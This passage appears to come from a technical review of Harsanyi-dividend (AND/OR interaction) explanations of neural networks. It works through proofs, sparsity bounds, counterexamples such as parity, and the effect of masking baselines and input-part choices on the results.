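where the sum runs over every subset T of S, including S itself and the empty set ∅. This is the Harsanyi dividend. The economist John Harsanyi introduced it in 1963 to measure what a group of players creates together that no smaller group within it creates. Ren, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs*, applied it to neural networks, with the parts of an input as the players.

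For a single part, the formula gives I(a) = v(a) − v(∅), the change in output when only a is shown. For two parts, it gives I(ac) = v(ac) − v(a) − v(c) + v(∅), which is the change from showing both parts minus the sum of the changes from showing each one alone.

The table works through an input with three parts, a, b and c.

| Visible parts | Output | Calculation | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
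| a | 1 | 1 − 0 | 1 |
| b | 0 | 0 − 0 | 0 |
| c | 2 | 2 − 0 | 2 |
| a, b | 1 | 1 − (1 + 0) + 0 | 0 |
| a, c | 6 | 6 − (1 + 2) + 0 | 3 |
| b, c | 2 | 2 − (0 + 2) + 0 | 0 |
| a, b, c | 6.5 | 6.5 − (1 + 6 + 2) + (1 + 0 + 2) − 0 | 0.5 |

Only four effects are nonzero: a = 1, c = 2, ac = 3 and abc = 0.5. The predicted output for any masked version is the sum of the effects whose parts are all visible. If only a and c are visible, for example, the prediction is 1 + 2 + 3 = 6.

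The effect of ac is 3 because showing a raises the output by 1 when c is hidden and by 4 when c is visible. When b is also visible, the interaction between a and c is 6.5 − 1 − 2 + 0 = 3.5 instead of 3. The effect of abc is this increase of 0.5.

Dropping the 0.5 would shorten the explanation. The other three effects would still give the right output for seven of the eight versions, but they would give 6 instead of 6.5 for the complete input. They would also make b look irrelevant, although b adds 0.5 when a and c are both visible. Dropping c = 2 instead would cause a larger error, of 2, in all four versions that contain c.

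Dropping an effect of order |S| changes the prediction for 2^(n−|S|) versions of the input, so high-order effects matter little to the average error over all versions. But every effect contributes to the output for the complete input, which is usually the prediction people want explained. With ten parts, dropping 500 effects of size 0.01 would shift that prediction by 5 if they all had the same sign.

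### Why the effects add up

The matching property is that, for every set U of visible parts,

v(U) = Σ I(S), summed over every subset S of U.

The proof uses inclusion and exclusion. Replacing each I(S) by its definition turns the right-hand side into a long sum of outputs v(T) with plus and minus signs. Consider one of these sets T, and suppose it has k fewer parts than U. The output v(T) appears once for every set S that contains T and lies within U. To form such an S, one adds m of the k missing parts to T. There are C(k, m) ways to choose them, and v(T) then has the sign (−1)^m. Its total coefficient is

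C(k, 0) − C(k, 1) + C(k, 2) − … + (−1)^k C(k, k) = (1 − 1)^k,

which is zero whenever k is at least 1. The only output left is v(U) itself, where k = 0 and the coefficient is 1.

In the example, v(a) appears with a plus sign in I(a), a minus sign in I(ab) and I(ac), and a plus sign in I(abc). Adding up all the effects for the complete input cancels v(a) and every other output except v(abc).

Ren and colleagues also prove that the Harsanyi dividend is the only formula for AND effects with this property. With every variable hidden, the sum contains only I(∅), so I(∅) must equal v(∅). With only variable a visible, the sum is I(∅) + I(a), which fixes I(a). Each larger set adds one equation and one unknown, so every effect is uniquely determined.

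The uniqueness holds only among descriptions of the outputs as a sum of AND effects. It does not show that this is the right form, or that the network computes its outputs this way.

Ren and colleagues checked their method on functions with known AND terms, such as x₁x₃ + x₃x₄x₅ + x₄x₆, where each x is 0 or 1. It recovered every term, as the uniqueness theorem guarantees. They also tested networks that they had trained to imitate known logical rules. This test was more informative because nothing guaranteed that the networks would learn the combinations in those rules. They compared each network's strongest interactions with those combinations, using a score on which 1 means perfect overlap. Two network designs scored 0.97 and 0.98.

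### The link to Shapley values

The Shapley value, which the SHAP method uses, gives each input part one number. When the parts are revealed one at a time, the output can change as each one appears. A part's Shapley value is the change in output when it appears, averaged over all possible orders.

Sharing every AND effect equally among its members gives the same number. In the example, a receives its own effect of 1, half of the 3 and a third of the 0.5, or about 2.67. By the same rule, b receives about 0.17 and c about 3.67. The three shares add up to 6.5, the difference between the output with everything visible and the output with everything hidden.

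The sharing loses information, because the Shapley values 2.67, 0.17 and 3.67 don't show that a and c have a joint effect. Someone who treated these values as separate contributions would predict 2.67 for a alone, but the network gives 1.

Ren and colleagues measured this kind of error in a network that classified the sentiment of sentences. The average squared difference between the network's output on masked sentences and the sum of the values for the visible parts was 15.8 for Shapley values and about 0.000000000001 for Harsanyi effects. The second figure is rounding error, because the matching property guarantees that the true difference is zero. The comparison is a little unfair to Shapley values, which divide up the output for the complete input and are not meant to predict outputs for masked versions.

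### OR interactions

AND effects are a clumsy way to describe parts that can substitute for one another. *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs* (Li and Zhang, 2023) gives the example of a review that calls a film "boring and disappointing". Either word alone makes the review negative, so the effect disappears only when both are hidden.

Suppose the output is 1 when at least one of three parts is visible and 0 when all are hidden. Each part then has an AND effect of 1. Two visible parts would give 2 instead of 1, so each of the three pairs needs an effect of −1. With all three parts visible, these effects sum to 3 − 3 = 0, so the triple needs an effect of 1. Using only AND interactions, the rule therefore takes seven terms, three of them negative, and the same rule for k parts takes 2^k − 1 terms. An explanation that allows OR interactions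 needs only one term, which adds 1 when at least one of the parts is visible.

The effect of an OR interaction among the parts in a non-empty set S is

I_OR(S) = −Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) v(N∖T), summed over every subset T of S,

where N is the set of all the parts and N∖T is what remains visible when T is hidden. The formula is the Harsanyi dividend with "visible" and "hidden" swapped, and with its sign reversed. The AND effect of a single part is what the output gains when only that part is visible. Its OR effect is what the output loses when only that part is hidden.

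Similarly, the output for any masked version is v(∅) plus every OR effect with at least one visible part. This follows from the AND proof with visible and hidden parts swapped. Starting from the complete input, an OR effect is removed only when all its parts are hidden, just as an AND effect is added only when all its parts are visible. Li and Zhang prove that the OR formula is also unique.

So the same outputs have one unique description in AND effects and another in OR effects. In the example with a, b and c, the OR effects are a = 4.5, b = 0.5, c = 5.5, ab = −0.5, ac = −3.5, bc = −0.5 and abc = 0.5. Like the four AND effects, they reproduce all eight outputs exactly. But a reader would conclude from the AND effects that a and c reinforce each other, even though the OR effect for the same pair is large and negative.

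### Dividing the output between the two

The group assumes that a network's output is the sum of an AND component and an OR component, v = v_AND + v_OR, and applies the matching formula to each. Chen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs*, show that the two sets of effects together match every masked output however the researcher divides v. An input with n parts has 2ⁿ masked outputs but nearly 2ⁿ⁺¹ effects to match them with, so infinitely many explanations are exact.

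To choose among them, Li and Zhang write the components as

v_AND(T) = ½v(T) + γ(T) and v_OR(T) = ½v(T) − γ(T),

with one adjustable number γ(T) for each masked version. A computer starts with every γ at zero, calculates all the effects and adds up their sizes, ignoring signs. It then adjusts the γs to make this total as small as possible. The total acts as a penalty on large effects. It stands in for the number of terms, which is much harder to minimise directly, and it tends to push many effects to zero.

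For the rule "any of three parts", dividing the output equally between the AND and OR components gives seven AND effects of size ½ and one OR effect of size ½, a total of 4. Assigning the whole output to the OR component leaves one effect of size 1. No division has a smaller total, because the effects must add up to the change in output between everything hidden and everything visible, which is 1.

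The fit also allows a small mismatch with the network, partly because a high-order effect combines many outputs and small fluctuations in them can add up. A tenth-order effect combines 1,024 outputs, so an error of 0.01 in each could shift it by as much as 10.24. The tolerance also shortens the explanation. Li and Zhang suggest a tolerance of 5% of the difference between the network's outputs on the complete and fully masked inputs. Zhang and colleagues use 2% of the average difference across inputs in their study of how symbolic patterns emerge. In the study of fine-tuning, Zhang and colleagues use 1% of the difference for each input.

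In the example the difference is 6.5, so a 5% tolerance is 0.325. The effects a = 1, c = 2 and ac = 3.25 are then enough and b can be left out, because they add up to 6.25 for both ac and abc, where the network gives 6 and 6.5. A 2% tolerance is only 0.13, so the explanation must include b. Any sum without b gives the same output for ac and abc, so it misses at least one of them by 0.25 or more.

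Even with no tolerance, the penalty may not narrow the choice to a single explanation. The original effects in the example, a = 1, c = 2, ac = 3 and abc = 0.5, have a total size of 6.5. Another exact explanation has the AND effects c = 1, ac = 4 and abc = 0.5, plus an OR effect of 1 for a and c. It also has four terms with a total size of 6.5. The two explanations differ on whether a has an effect of its own and on how strongly a and c combine, but they fit the network's outputs equally well and have the same penalty.

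Chen and colleagues found that this is a serious problem in practice. They ran the fit twice on the same sentence and the same trained BERT language model, changing only the starting values of the γs. Only 21% of the 100 strongest interactions were the same in both runs. They attribute this to different local minima with similar penalties. The penalty is a convex function of the γs, so every local minimum is also a global minimum. But many divisions can tie for the lowest penalty, as in the example. Chen and colleagues respond by looking for interactions that several networks share.

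This ambiguity also affects comparisons between prompts. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) made trivial changes to the wording around multiple-choice questions, such as replacing "Answers" with "ANSWERS". In the cases they examined where the model kept its answer, 60–80% of the salient interactions reversed sign or changed in size by more than a factor of two. They conclude that this reveals hidden instability in the model. That may be right, but some of the change could also come from the fit. Running the fit repeatedly on an unchanged prompt would show how much.

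When Ren and colleagues first applied the Harsanyi dividend to networks, they warned against choosing effects purely by optimisation, because such effects could match the outputs closely and still not be reliable explanations. They instead calculated the AND effects by the formula and removed only small ones. The later fit still uses the AND and OR formulas, but they no longer constrain the result, because any collection of AND and OR effects that matches the outputs corresponds to some choice of the γs. Which collection is chosen therefore depends entirely on the penalty. Chen and colleagues defend the penalty by appealing to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation, but acknowledge that there is no standard way to find a division that reveals what the network encodes.

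### Matching works for any function

The proof of the matching property requires only that each masked version of the input be assigned a number. It doesn't depend on neurons, weights or training, so the property holds whatever the source of the numbers.

Suppose someone fills in the eight outputs by rolling a die and gets 3 when everything is hidden, then 1, 4 and 1 for a, b and c, then 5, 2 and 6 for ab, ac and bc, and 5 for abc. The formula gives I(∅) = 3, I(a) = −2, I(b) = 1, I(c) = −2, I(ab) = 3, I(ac) = 3, I(bc) = 4 and I(abc) = −5. These effects reproduce every roll exactly. For bc, the sum is 3 + 1 − 2 + 4 = 6. But the 6 came from a die roll, so the effect of 4 does not describe any process in which b and c combined.

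Mathematicians call this result Möbius inversion, and it appears in work on different subjects. *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* (2026) states it for any function that assigns a number to each subset of a collection, and uses it to study the value of items in a memory. *Möbius transforms and Shapley values for vector-valued functions* (2025) extends it to quantities attached to the nodes of a directed graph without cycles.

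Exact matching is therefore not evidence that a network computes its output using ANDs and ORs. Qin and colleagues go too far when they cite the theorem to justify treating interactions as the inference patterns that make up a model's internal logic.

Li and Zhang (2023) acknowledge in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* that the effects might be "just a mathematical transformation" that makes the sum come out right, or a "mathematical game" without clear meaning. They propose checking whether a few effects account for most of the output, whether the same interactions recur in other inputs and other networks, and whether each interaction consistently favours the same category. The die rolls fail the first check because none of the eight effects is small enough to ignore.

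## Why a few interactions suffice, and when they do not

People can read an interaction-based explanation only if most of the possible effects are close to zero, which the Shanghai group calls sparsity. In their 2023 experiments, Li and Zhang found about 20 to 80 salient interactions per input, counting an interaction as salient if its effect was larger than 5% of the largest effect for that input. They had no proof that networks should be sparse in this sense, and thought there might not be one. Ren and colleagues published a proof in 2024 that relies on three conditions, and Zhang and colleagues published a different version in August 2026.

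### Three conditions on the network

The 2024 proof works with averages. Let n be the number of parts, and let ū(m) be the network's average output over all masked versions with exactly m visible parts, minus its output with everything hidden. In the earlier example with parts a, b and c, ū(1) = 1, ū(2) = 3 and ū(3) = 6.5. The conditions are:

- *No very high orders.* Every interaction among more than M parts has an effect of zero.
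- *Monotonicity.* The average ū(m) never falls as m rises.
- *Bounded drop.* For any m′ smaller than m, ū(m′) ≥ (m′/m)^p ū(m), where p is a positive constant.

A small p means that masking lowers the average output only a little. When half the parts are hidden, at least half of the average output must remain if p is 1 and a quarter if p is 2, but only about a thousandth if p is 10. The example with a, b and c requires a p of about 1.9.

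Ren and colleagues regard all three as ordinary features of a well-trained network. They think a network would learn an AND interaction among 100 words, for example, only by overfitting, or memorising quirks of its training examples. Zhang and colleagues still rely on these conditions in their study of fine-tuning. They say the drop is bounded because a trained network can often classify a partly hidden input from local information in the parts that remain. Monotonicity only has to hold on average. Revealing the word "not" may lower the score for a positive review, as long as revealing one more word raises the score on average.

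The proof connects these averages to the interactions. Let A(k) be the sum of all effects of order k. Then

ū(m) = Σ [C(m, k) / C(n, k)] A(k), summed over k from 1 to m.

The fraction in brackets is the chance that all k parts of an interaction are visible when m randomly chosen parts are visible. In the example, A(1) = 3, A(2) = 3 and A(3) = 0.5. With two of the three parts visible, each part is visible two thirds of the time and each pair a third of the time, so ū(2) = ⅔ × 3 + ⅓ × 3 = 3.

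Monotonicity keeps every average at or above zero, and the bounded drop keeps ū(m) at or below m^p × ū(1). Because there are no interactions above order M, only M sums determine all these averages. Large sums of different orders could cancel in one average, but Ren and colleagues prove that they cannot cancel in all of them, because the fractions change with m. The theorem therefore limits each sum A(k) to at most about n^(p+δ) times ū(1), plus smaller terms. With ten parts, p = 1.5 and δ = 0, the main term is about 32 times ū(1).

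The theorem's weak point is δ, whose upper limit depends on the order sums A(k). Getting a numerical result from the theorem therefore requires first measuring the network's interactions.

### Why cancellation weakens the bound

A small sum does not guarantee a small number of interactions, because positive and negative effects can cancel. Ren and colleagues allow for this with a ratio η(k), which is A(k) divided by the total size of the order-k effects, ignoring signs. It is 1 if all the effects are positive and 0 if they cancel completely. If τ is the threshold for a salient effect, the number of salient interactions of order k is at most

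|A(k)| / (τ |η(k)|).

Suppose the effects add up to 1 and the threshold is 0.5. Without cancellation, there can be at most two salient effects. If η is 0.1 there can be up to 20, and if it is 0.01 there can be up to 200. If the effects cancel completely, their sum does not limit how many can be salient.

Dividing |A(k)| by |η(k)| gives back the total size of the effects, so the formula means that if this total is X, at most X/τ effects can be as large as τ. That is true of any list of numbers, just as someone with £10 in coins worth at least 50p each can have no more than 20 coins. The only part of the argument specific to networks is the evidence that their effects do not cancel too much. Measuring η exactly requires calculating every effect, and anyone who has done that can count the large ones directly.

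The conditions on averages take less computation to check. Ren and colleagues suggest sampling a few masked versions for each number of visible parts, which gives estimates of ū(m) and p without running the network on all 2ⁿ versions. Those estimates cannot be used to determine η.

### The 2024 measurements

Ren and colleagues tested their theorem on OPT-1.3B, LLaMA-7B and Aquila-7B, three language models that were already old by 2026. The models predicted the next word of 1,000 passages from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. In each passage, ten meaningful words served as the parts, which gives 1,024 possible AND interactions. The team discarded passages where the model predicted a word such as "the" or where revealing the ten words raised the model's score too little.

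| | OPT-1.3B | LLaMA-7B | Aquila-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages that met the monotonicity condition | 89.9% | 84.5% | 87.5% |
| Average salient interactions in those passages | 29 | 51 | 30 |
| Average salient interactions in the other passages | 43 | 80 | 66 |
| Average upper bound | 198 | 293 | 184 |

The measured p was about 0.9 to 1.5. A small network trained on a table of television news data had 54 salient interactions on average, compared with a bound of 229.

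Passages that failed the monotonicity condition had more salient interactions than the others, but still under a tenth of the possible number. The conditions are therefore evidently not necessary for sparsity, and something else may also be producing it. The number of salient interactions also varied widely between passages. For OPT-1.3B the mean was 29 and the standard deviation was 52, so some passages must have had far more than 29.

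The condition about high orders restricted very little in this test. Ren and colleagues set M to 9 with ten parts, which excludes only the interaction among all ten. They do have separate evidence that high-order effects in these models were usually close to zero.

The bound is the total size of the effects divided by the threshold, so it also measures that total. The threshold was 5% of the largest effect, so a bound of 198 means that the effects together were about ten times as large as the largest one. For LLaMA-7B they were about 15 times as large. These totals are modest for 1,024 effects, and they are better evidence of how concentrated the effects were than the comparison between count and bound.

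A threshold tied to the largest effect can make an explanation look shorter than it is. If one effect were 10 and a thousand others were 0.4, only one would count as salient, although the rest would add up to 400. Ren and colleagues reply that most effects below the threshold are really zero, because they think the sum defining an effect would rarely be tiny but not zero. But they also report that the effects below the threshold shrink gradually, roughly exponentially from the largest to the smallest, so the choice of threshold partly determines how many effects count as salient.

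### Two criteria in the 2026 version

In August 2026, Zhang and colleagues replaced the three conditions with two. They kept monotonicity and added smoothness, which limits how abruptly the average output can change. If v̄(k) is the average output with k parts visible, smoothness requires

|v̄(k+2) − 2v̄(k+1) + v̄(k)| ≤ C/n

for every k from 0 to n − 2, where C is a constant. The left-hand side is the change in the gain from revealing one more part. With the outputs scaled so that the complete input gives 1, the averages in the example with a, b and c are 0, 0.15, 0.46 and 1. The gains are 0.15, 0.31 and 0.54, and the larger of the two changes between them is 0.23. With three parts, C must therefore be at least 0.69.

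The team reports that both criteria hold for most inputs in the models they tested. For image networks, they checked the criteria on 13 regions covering nearly the whole image, but extracted and counted the interactions on a different set of ten smaller regions.

The new upper bound on the number of salient interactions is

U = M / (ηε).

Here ε is both the tolerance of the fit and the threshold for a salient effect, and η measures cancellation across the AND and OR effects of all orders. M, which earlier meant the highest order, is now the smallest total size of the order sums that can reproduce the average outputs to within ε.

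If the output is scaled to be 1 for the complete input and 0 for the fully masked input, the effects must add up to about 1, so M cannot be much less than 1. With ε at 0.02 and no cancellation, the bound is then about 50. Zhang and colleagues measured an average η of 0.376 for language models and 0.247 for image networks, which would raise the bound to about 133 and 202. They found η above 0.1, the value at which the bound would be 500, for at least 96.6% of inputs to language models and 86.9% of inputs to image networks.

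They acknowledge that they have not derived how η is distributed. This is a large gap in the proof, because monotonicity and smoothness alone do not limit the number of interactions. For example, ten parts might each have an effect of 0.1, so that the average output rises in a straight line from 0 to 1. If each of the 252 possible groups of five parts also has an AND interaction, with an effect of 0.1 for half the groups and −0.1 for the other half, the added effects cancel in every average. The line stays straight, so both criteria still hold, and M doesn't change. But the number of salient interactions rises from 10 to 262, and the only quantity in the formula that changes is η, which falls from 1 to about 0.04.

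The measured values of η also depend on how the group extracts interactions. Its method penalizes the total size of the effects, which is the denominator of η, so the penalty tends to raise η. The same network could have a lower η without it.

To estimate how large M usually is, Zhang and colleagues generated 10,000 random sequences of averages that met both criteria, for each combination of n, C and ε, and took the 95th percentile of M. One in 20 of these sequences has a larger M, and real networks may produce sequences unlike these random ones. A network's actual order sums can also be larger than the minimum that fits its averages, in which case the argument from total size gives a higher limit than M/(ηε).

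The proof shows that trained networks are sparse if their average outputs behave well and the effects of their interactions don't cancel too much. The evidence for the second condition comes from measurement.

### A hundred terms for a thousand outputs

The counts are consistent across many kinds of network. Zhang and colleagues tested four image networks on 1,000 photographs, language models with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters on 100 sentences, and a network that classifies three-dimensional shapes on 100 motorbikes. The average number of salient interactions per input ranged from 10.2 to 79.1 across models, out of 2,048 possible AND and OR effects for the image and language models and 1,024 for the shape network. Larger models did not have noticeably more or fewer salient interactions than smaller ones. *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?* (2026) reports a similar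 figure, typically no more than 5,000 over 100 inputs, or an average of 50 per input.

The team then kept only the 100 largest effects for each input and compared the shortened sum with the network's output on every masked version. The sum accounted for 99.7% of the variation in the network's outputs (R² = 0.997, with a standard deviation of 0.002 across models). The remaining 0.3% corresponds to a typical error of about 5.5% of the outputs' standard deviation, since the square root of 0.003 is about 0.055.

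This is a close match, but the fit is designed to produce few terms. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and say the question is whether the result is sparse in practice. By a standard result in linear programming, the penalty can always reach its minimum with at most 1,024 nonzero effects, one for each masked output, even if the outputs are random. Half of the 2,048 candidates can therefore drop out for reasons unrelated to the network, so it is fairer to compare the counts with 1,024.

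The penalty cannot explain the rest, because a sum of 100 effects has far too little freedom to match 1,024 arbitrary outputs closely. The networks' outputs must therefore have some regularity that die rolls lack. The 2024 counts support this. Ren and colleagues used only AND effects for those counts, so the fit could not shorten the explanation by moving effects between AND and OR, although it could still adjust each output by up to 4% of the difference between the outputs for the complete and fully masked inputs.

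A more serious limitation is that the team calculates R² on the same masked versions it used for the fit. The fit uses all 1,024, so none are left to test a prediction. After discarding the smaller effects, the team also adds a constant for each input to correct the average error. R² therefore measures how well 100 terms summarise known outputs. It is also an average over all the masked versions, so it does not show how accurate the shortened sum is for the complete input.

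Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) did test prediction in *SPEX*. Their method handles inputs with up to about 1,000 parts, too many for every masked version to be run. It fits a sum of interactions to a limited number of versions, and the team scored it on 10,000 randomly masked versions of each input. On long inputs, it reconstructed language models' outputs up to 20% better than methods that give each part a single number. Kang and colleagues say the method can fail if a model's interactions are not sparse, so its success on random versions is evidence that they are sparse. This supports the Shanghai group's claim only indirectly, because the method describes outputs with a Fourier transform instead of ANDs and ORs.

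Ten parts have 10 single effects and 45 pairs, so 100 terms leave room for all of these and 45 larger sets. An easy check would be to fit the same outputs with an ordinary statistical model that uses only the 55 single and pair effects. If that fit also came close to 0.997, the 100-term result would mostly show that the outputs change in a simple way as parts appear, and higher-order ANDs and ORs would add little.

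Research from outside the Shanghai group offers some evidence for this kind of simplicity. In *Learning to Understand*, Kang, Erginbas and colleagues (2024) calculated AND effects for three models with about 20 parts per input. Two were language models, one for judging sentiment and one for answering multiple-choice questions. The third diagnosed breast cancer with XGBoost, which combines many decision trees and is not a neural network. In nearly all cases, low-order effects were enough for a good approximation. Sparsity also appears in decision trees, which fits the Shanghai group's view that it does not depend on a network's architecture, but also means that it is not a special sign of how neural networks reason.

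The same experiment shows how much the meaning of "few" depends on the number of parts. An R² close to 1 took up to a few thousand AND effects. That is well under 1% of the more than one million effects possible with 20 parts, so the models were very sparse in that sense, but it is still too many terms for anyone to read. Kang and colleagues used only ANDs, so adding OR effects might have shortened the list. With ten parts, 50 terms is about 5% of the 1,024 outputs, while 5% with 20 parts would be over 50,000 terms. The percentage therefore has to fall quickly as the number of parts grows for explanations to stay readable.

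Salient interactions are often related, which may help readers. *ProxySPEX* (2025) reports that important high-order interactions in language models usually come with important interactions among some of the same parts. This finding is for a Fourier description like the one in *SPEX*, but if AND effects behave similarly, a list of 50 may consist of a few families, such as "laws of motion" together with "laws" and "motion". The list would then be easier to organise, but its 50 interactions would not be 50 separate patterns of inference.

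### Rules that need many terms

Some functions have no short sum of AND effects. The clearest example is parity. Suppose the output is 1 when an odd number of parts is visible and 0 otherwise. The effects are:

- for one part, 1 − 0 = 1;
- for two parts, 0 − (1 + 1) + 0 = −2;
- for three parts, 1 − (0 + 0 + 0) + (1 + 1 + 1) − 0 = 4.

Each additional part multiplies the effect by −2, so the effects are nonzero at every order. With ten parts there are 1,023 nonzero effects, and the interaction among all ten has an effect of −512, although the output is always 0 or 1. The averages alternate between 0 and 1, starting at 0, which violates monotonicity and, unless C is at least 20, smoothness.

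OR effects help only a little. Three parts require seven AND effects, but only five terms if ORs are allowed: −1 for each part, 2 for the AND of all three and 2 for the OR of all three. With ten parts, the AND and OR effects of order ten must still have a combined size of at least 512.

The rule can be stated symbolically in one short sentence, and a system that could use the word "odd" would need a single term for it. A long list of interactions therefore shows that a function has no short description in terms of interactions, but it may still have a short symbolic description of another kind.

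Ren and colleagues argue that parity is not typical of classification tasks. They trained a small network to judge whether a sequence of ten binary digits contained an odd number of ones, and it got all 1,000 training sequences right. Its p was between about 9.9 and 19.7, compared with 0.9 to 1.5 for the language models. A network can evidently learn such a rule, and when it does, the bounded-drop condition barely limits the number of interactions.

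Ordinary language contains small cases of parity, because each negation reverses what came before. In Kang and colleagues' analysis of their sentiment model, for example, "never" and "fails" each have a negative effect in the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", but the two together have a strongly positive one. Two words that reverse each other need only three effects. A chain of three would need seven and a chain of ten 1,023, but people rarely write such sentences, which may be one reason parity does not prevent sparsity in practice.

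Ren and colleagues list several other exceptions. Random noise in the outputs produces many small effects. A rule that detects sky if any one of many patches is blue is an exception only for explanations that don't use ORs. Periodic functions, such as the sine of the sum of the visible parts' values, are also exceptions.

Whether a sine is sparse depends on how much of the wave the input covers. If each of ten parts adds 90 degrees to the angle, the output cycles through 0, 1, 0 and −1 as parts are added. The AND effects of orders four and eight are then all zero, but the other 768 are not, and the effect of order ten is −32. If each part adds only 9 degrees, the ten parts together cover a quarter of the wave, where the sine curves only slightly from one part to the next. Each part then has an effect of about 0.156 and each pair about −0.004. With a threshold of 5% of the largest effect,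 only the ten single-part effects are salient.

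## How masking, input parts and basis shape the result

Before calculating interactions, a researcher has to choose what to put in place of a hidden part, how to divide the input into parts, and what kind of terms to add up. These choices affect which interactions appear and how many are salient. The matching property holds whatever the researcher chooses, so it can't be used to decide between the options.

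### What to put in place of a hidden part

Researchers usually hide a part of the input by replacing it with a stand-in, called the baseline, because deleting it would change the shape of an image or the positions of the other words. In their 2023 experiments, Li and Zhang used the average value over all samples for tables and photographs, and zero for handwritten digits. For 3D objects, each made of about 2,500 points, they hid a part by moving its points to the object's centre. Zhang and colleagues still used this method for 3D objects in 2026. In sentences, they replaced a hidden word's embedding (the vector that represents the word inside the model) with a fixed one meant to carry no information.

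An interaction effect is always a comparison with the baseline. Suppose a loan model adds 2 points for every £10,000 of income, and an applicant earns £30,000. With a baseline of zero, the applicant's income has an effect of 6 points. With a baseline of £40,000, the average income, it has an effect of −2. Both figures are correct because each is relative to a different baseline.

The baseline can also change the number of interactions. Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021) give an example in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*. Let the output be (p − 2)(q − 3), with p = 3 and q = 4. If the baselines are 2 for p and 3 for q, hiding either variable makes the output zero, so the explanation is a single AND effect of 1. If both baselines are 1, the output is 2 with both variables hidden, −2 with only p visible, −1 with only q visible and 1 with both visible. The explanation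 then has a starting value of 2 and effects of −4 for p, −3 for q and 6 for the pair. For a product of this kind, the team proves that m wrong baselines can turn one interaction into as many as 2^m, which is 1,024 for ten wrong baselines.

Masking can also produce inputs unlike anything in the training data. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, for instance, hiding a motorbike's wheels leaves a dense clump of points in the middle of the object. Ren and colleagues describe similar problems with a picture of a bird. Painting the forehead, eyes and beak black might create a dark line that the network responds to as if it were a real feature. Blurring the forehead instead might leave enough of it visible for the network to keep using it, so part of the three regions' combined effect would seem to come from the eyes and beak alone.

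The calculation relies heavily on these unfamiliar inputs. An AND effect of ten parts combines 1,024 network outputs, all but one of which come from partly or fully masked inputs. If the network behaves oddly on those inputs, the explanation of the complete input will be odd too.

One remedy is to fill the gaps with values that are likely given the visible parts. This makes the inputs more natural, but it can put back what the researcher meant to hide. If the researcher hides "York" in "New York", a good guess will often restore it. Averaging over many guesses also takes more computing time.

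### Baselines chosen for simplicity

Ren and colleagues propose that a part of the input is truly absent when it triggers as few interactions as possible. In support, they report that images of random noise had far fewer salient interactions than ordinary images. They think that looking natural to a person is the wrong test for a baseline, because different networks respond to different things and a strange-looking value need not cause a strange response.

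To compare baselines, they masked random regions of 20 images from each of two datasets and added up the sizes of the remaining effects. The table gives this total as a share of the original image's total, after subtracting what random noise alone would produce, and a lower share is better.

| | Zero | Average | Blurring | Likely values | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.17 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
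| Small colour photographs | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.12 |

The average was the second-best baseline for digits and the worst for photographs. With zero as the baseline, masked digits had larger total effects than the originals, even after the subtraction. Li and Zhang nevertheless used zero for their digits.

Ren and colleagues learned the baselines by adjusting their values to shrink low-order effects, because they reasoned that a wrong baseline tends to break one high-order interaction into many lower-order ones. The learned baselines therefore have a built-in advantage in the table, where smaller effects also score better.

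The team also tested the method on 100 artificial functions where the right baseline for each variable was known to be 0 or 1. The learned value was closer to the right baseline than to the wrong one for about 98% of the variables, and for 87–92% in a second set of functions from other researchers, compared with 50% for guessing. But the "right" baseline in these tests was the value that switches an interaction off, which also gives the simplest description. The tests therefore show that the method can find the simplest description, but not whether that description is the correct one for a real network.

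The choice of baseline can matter a great deal to a user. Ren and colleagues explained a network that predicts income from census data. For one person, SHAP with its usual baselines rated marital status as important and occupation as unimportant. With the learned baselines, occupation had more influence than marital status. The team prefers the second result partly because it fits their experience of life. That makes the result plausible, but it isn't a reason to think the result describes the network.

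Even small changes to a baseline can affect how sparse an explanation is. In their study of sparse concepts, Ren and colleagues started with average values as the baseline and used a computer to adjust each one by at most a tenth of a standard deviation to make the explanation shorter. On 20 inputs from the television news data, this reduced the number of large effects. They acknowledge that sparsity depends on the baseline as well as the network, and that the best choice of baseline is an open problem. Comparing the number of salient interactions in two networks therefore requires treating their inputs in the same way.

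### Ten parts out of many

The number of parts is small mainly because running the network on every masked version takes so long. At 100 runs a second, it takes about 10 seconds for 10 parts, three hours for 20 and almost four days for 25. For 100 parts, it would take far longer than the age of the universe.

Zhang and colleagues' 2026 protocol for photographs masks features inside the network. The network's early layers turn the photograph into a feature map, a grid of numbers showing where simple patterns such as edges appear. The team divides this grid into 25 blocks and selects the ten with the highest average activation. To mask a block, they overwrite its features with a fixed baseline vector. This only approximately hides the matching patch of the photograph, because features just outside the block also depend on pixels in that patch.

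For language models, the team selects ten meaningful words or phrases by hand. For 3D motorbikes, it uses nine parts that people have labelled, such as the seat, the handle and the front wheel.

The other 15 blocks of a photograph stay visible throughout, so the "fully masked" image still shows 60% of its blocks. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their interactions match what the network does with the selected parts, but do not explain everything it does with the input.

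Leaving parts visible also changes the effects of the selected parts. In the earlier example with parts a, b and c, the AND effects were a = 1, c = 2, ac = 3 and abc = 0.5. Suppose a researcher selects only a and b and leaves c visible throughout. The output is then 2 with both hidden, 6 with a visible, 2 with b visible and 6.5 with both visible. The effect of a is 4 instead of 1, because it includes the interaction between a and c. The pair ab, which had no effect before, now has an effect of 0.5. Someone reading this explanation would conclude that a has an effect of 4 by itself, when 3 of that depends on c.

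Combining parts also hides interactions. If the researcher treats a and c as one part, that part has an effect of 6, and the interaction of 3 between them disappears from the list. Similarly, an explanation that treats "laws of motion" as one part cannot show whether the model's output depends on all three words or only on "motion". A researcher who chooses meaningful phrases by hand therefore builds into the explanation some of their own ideas about which words belong together.

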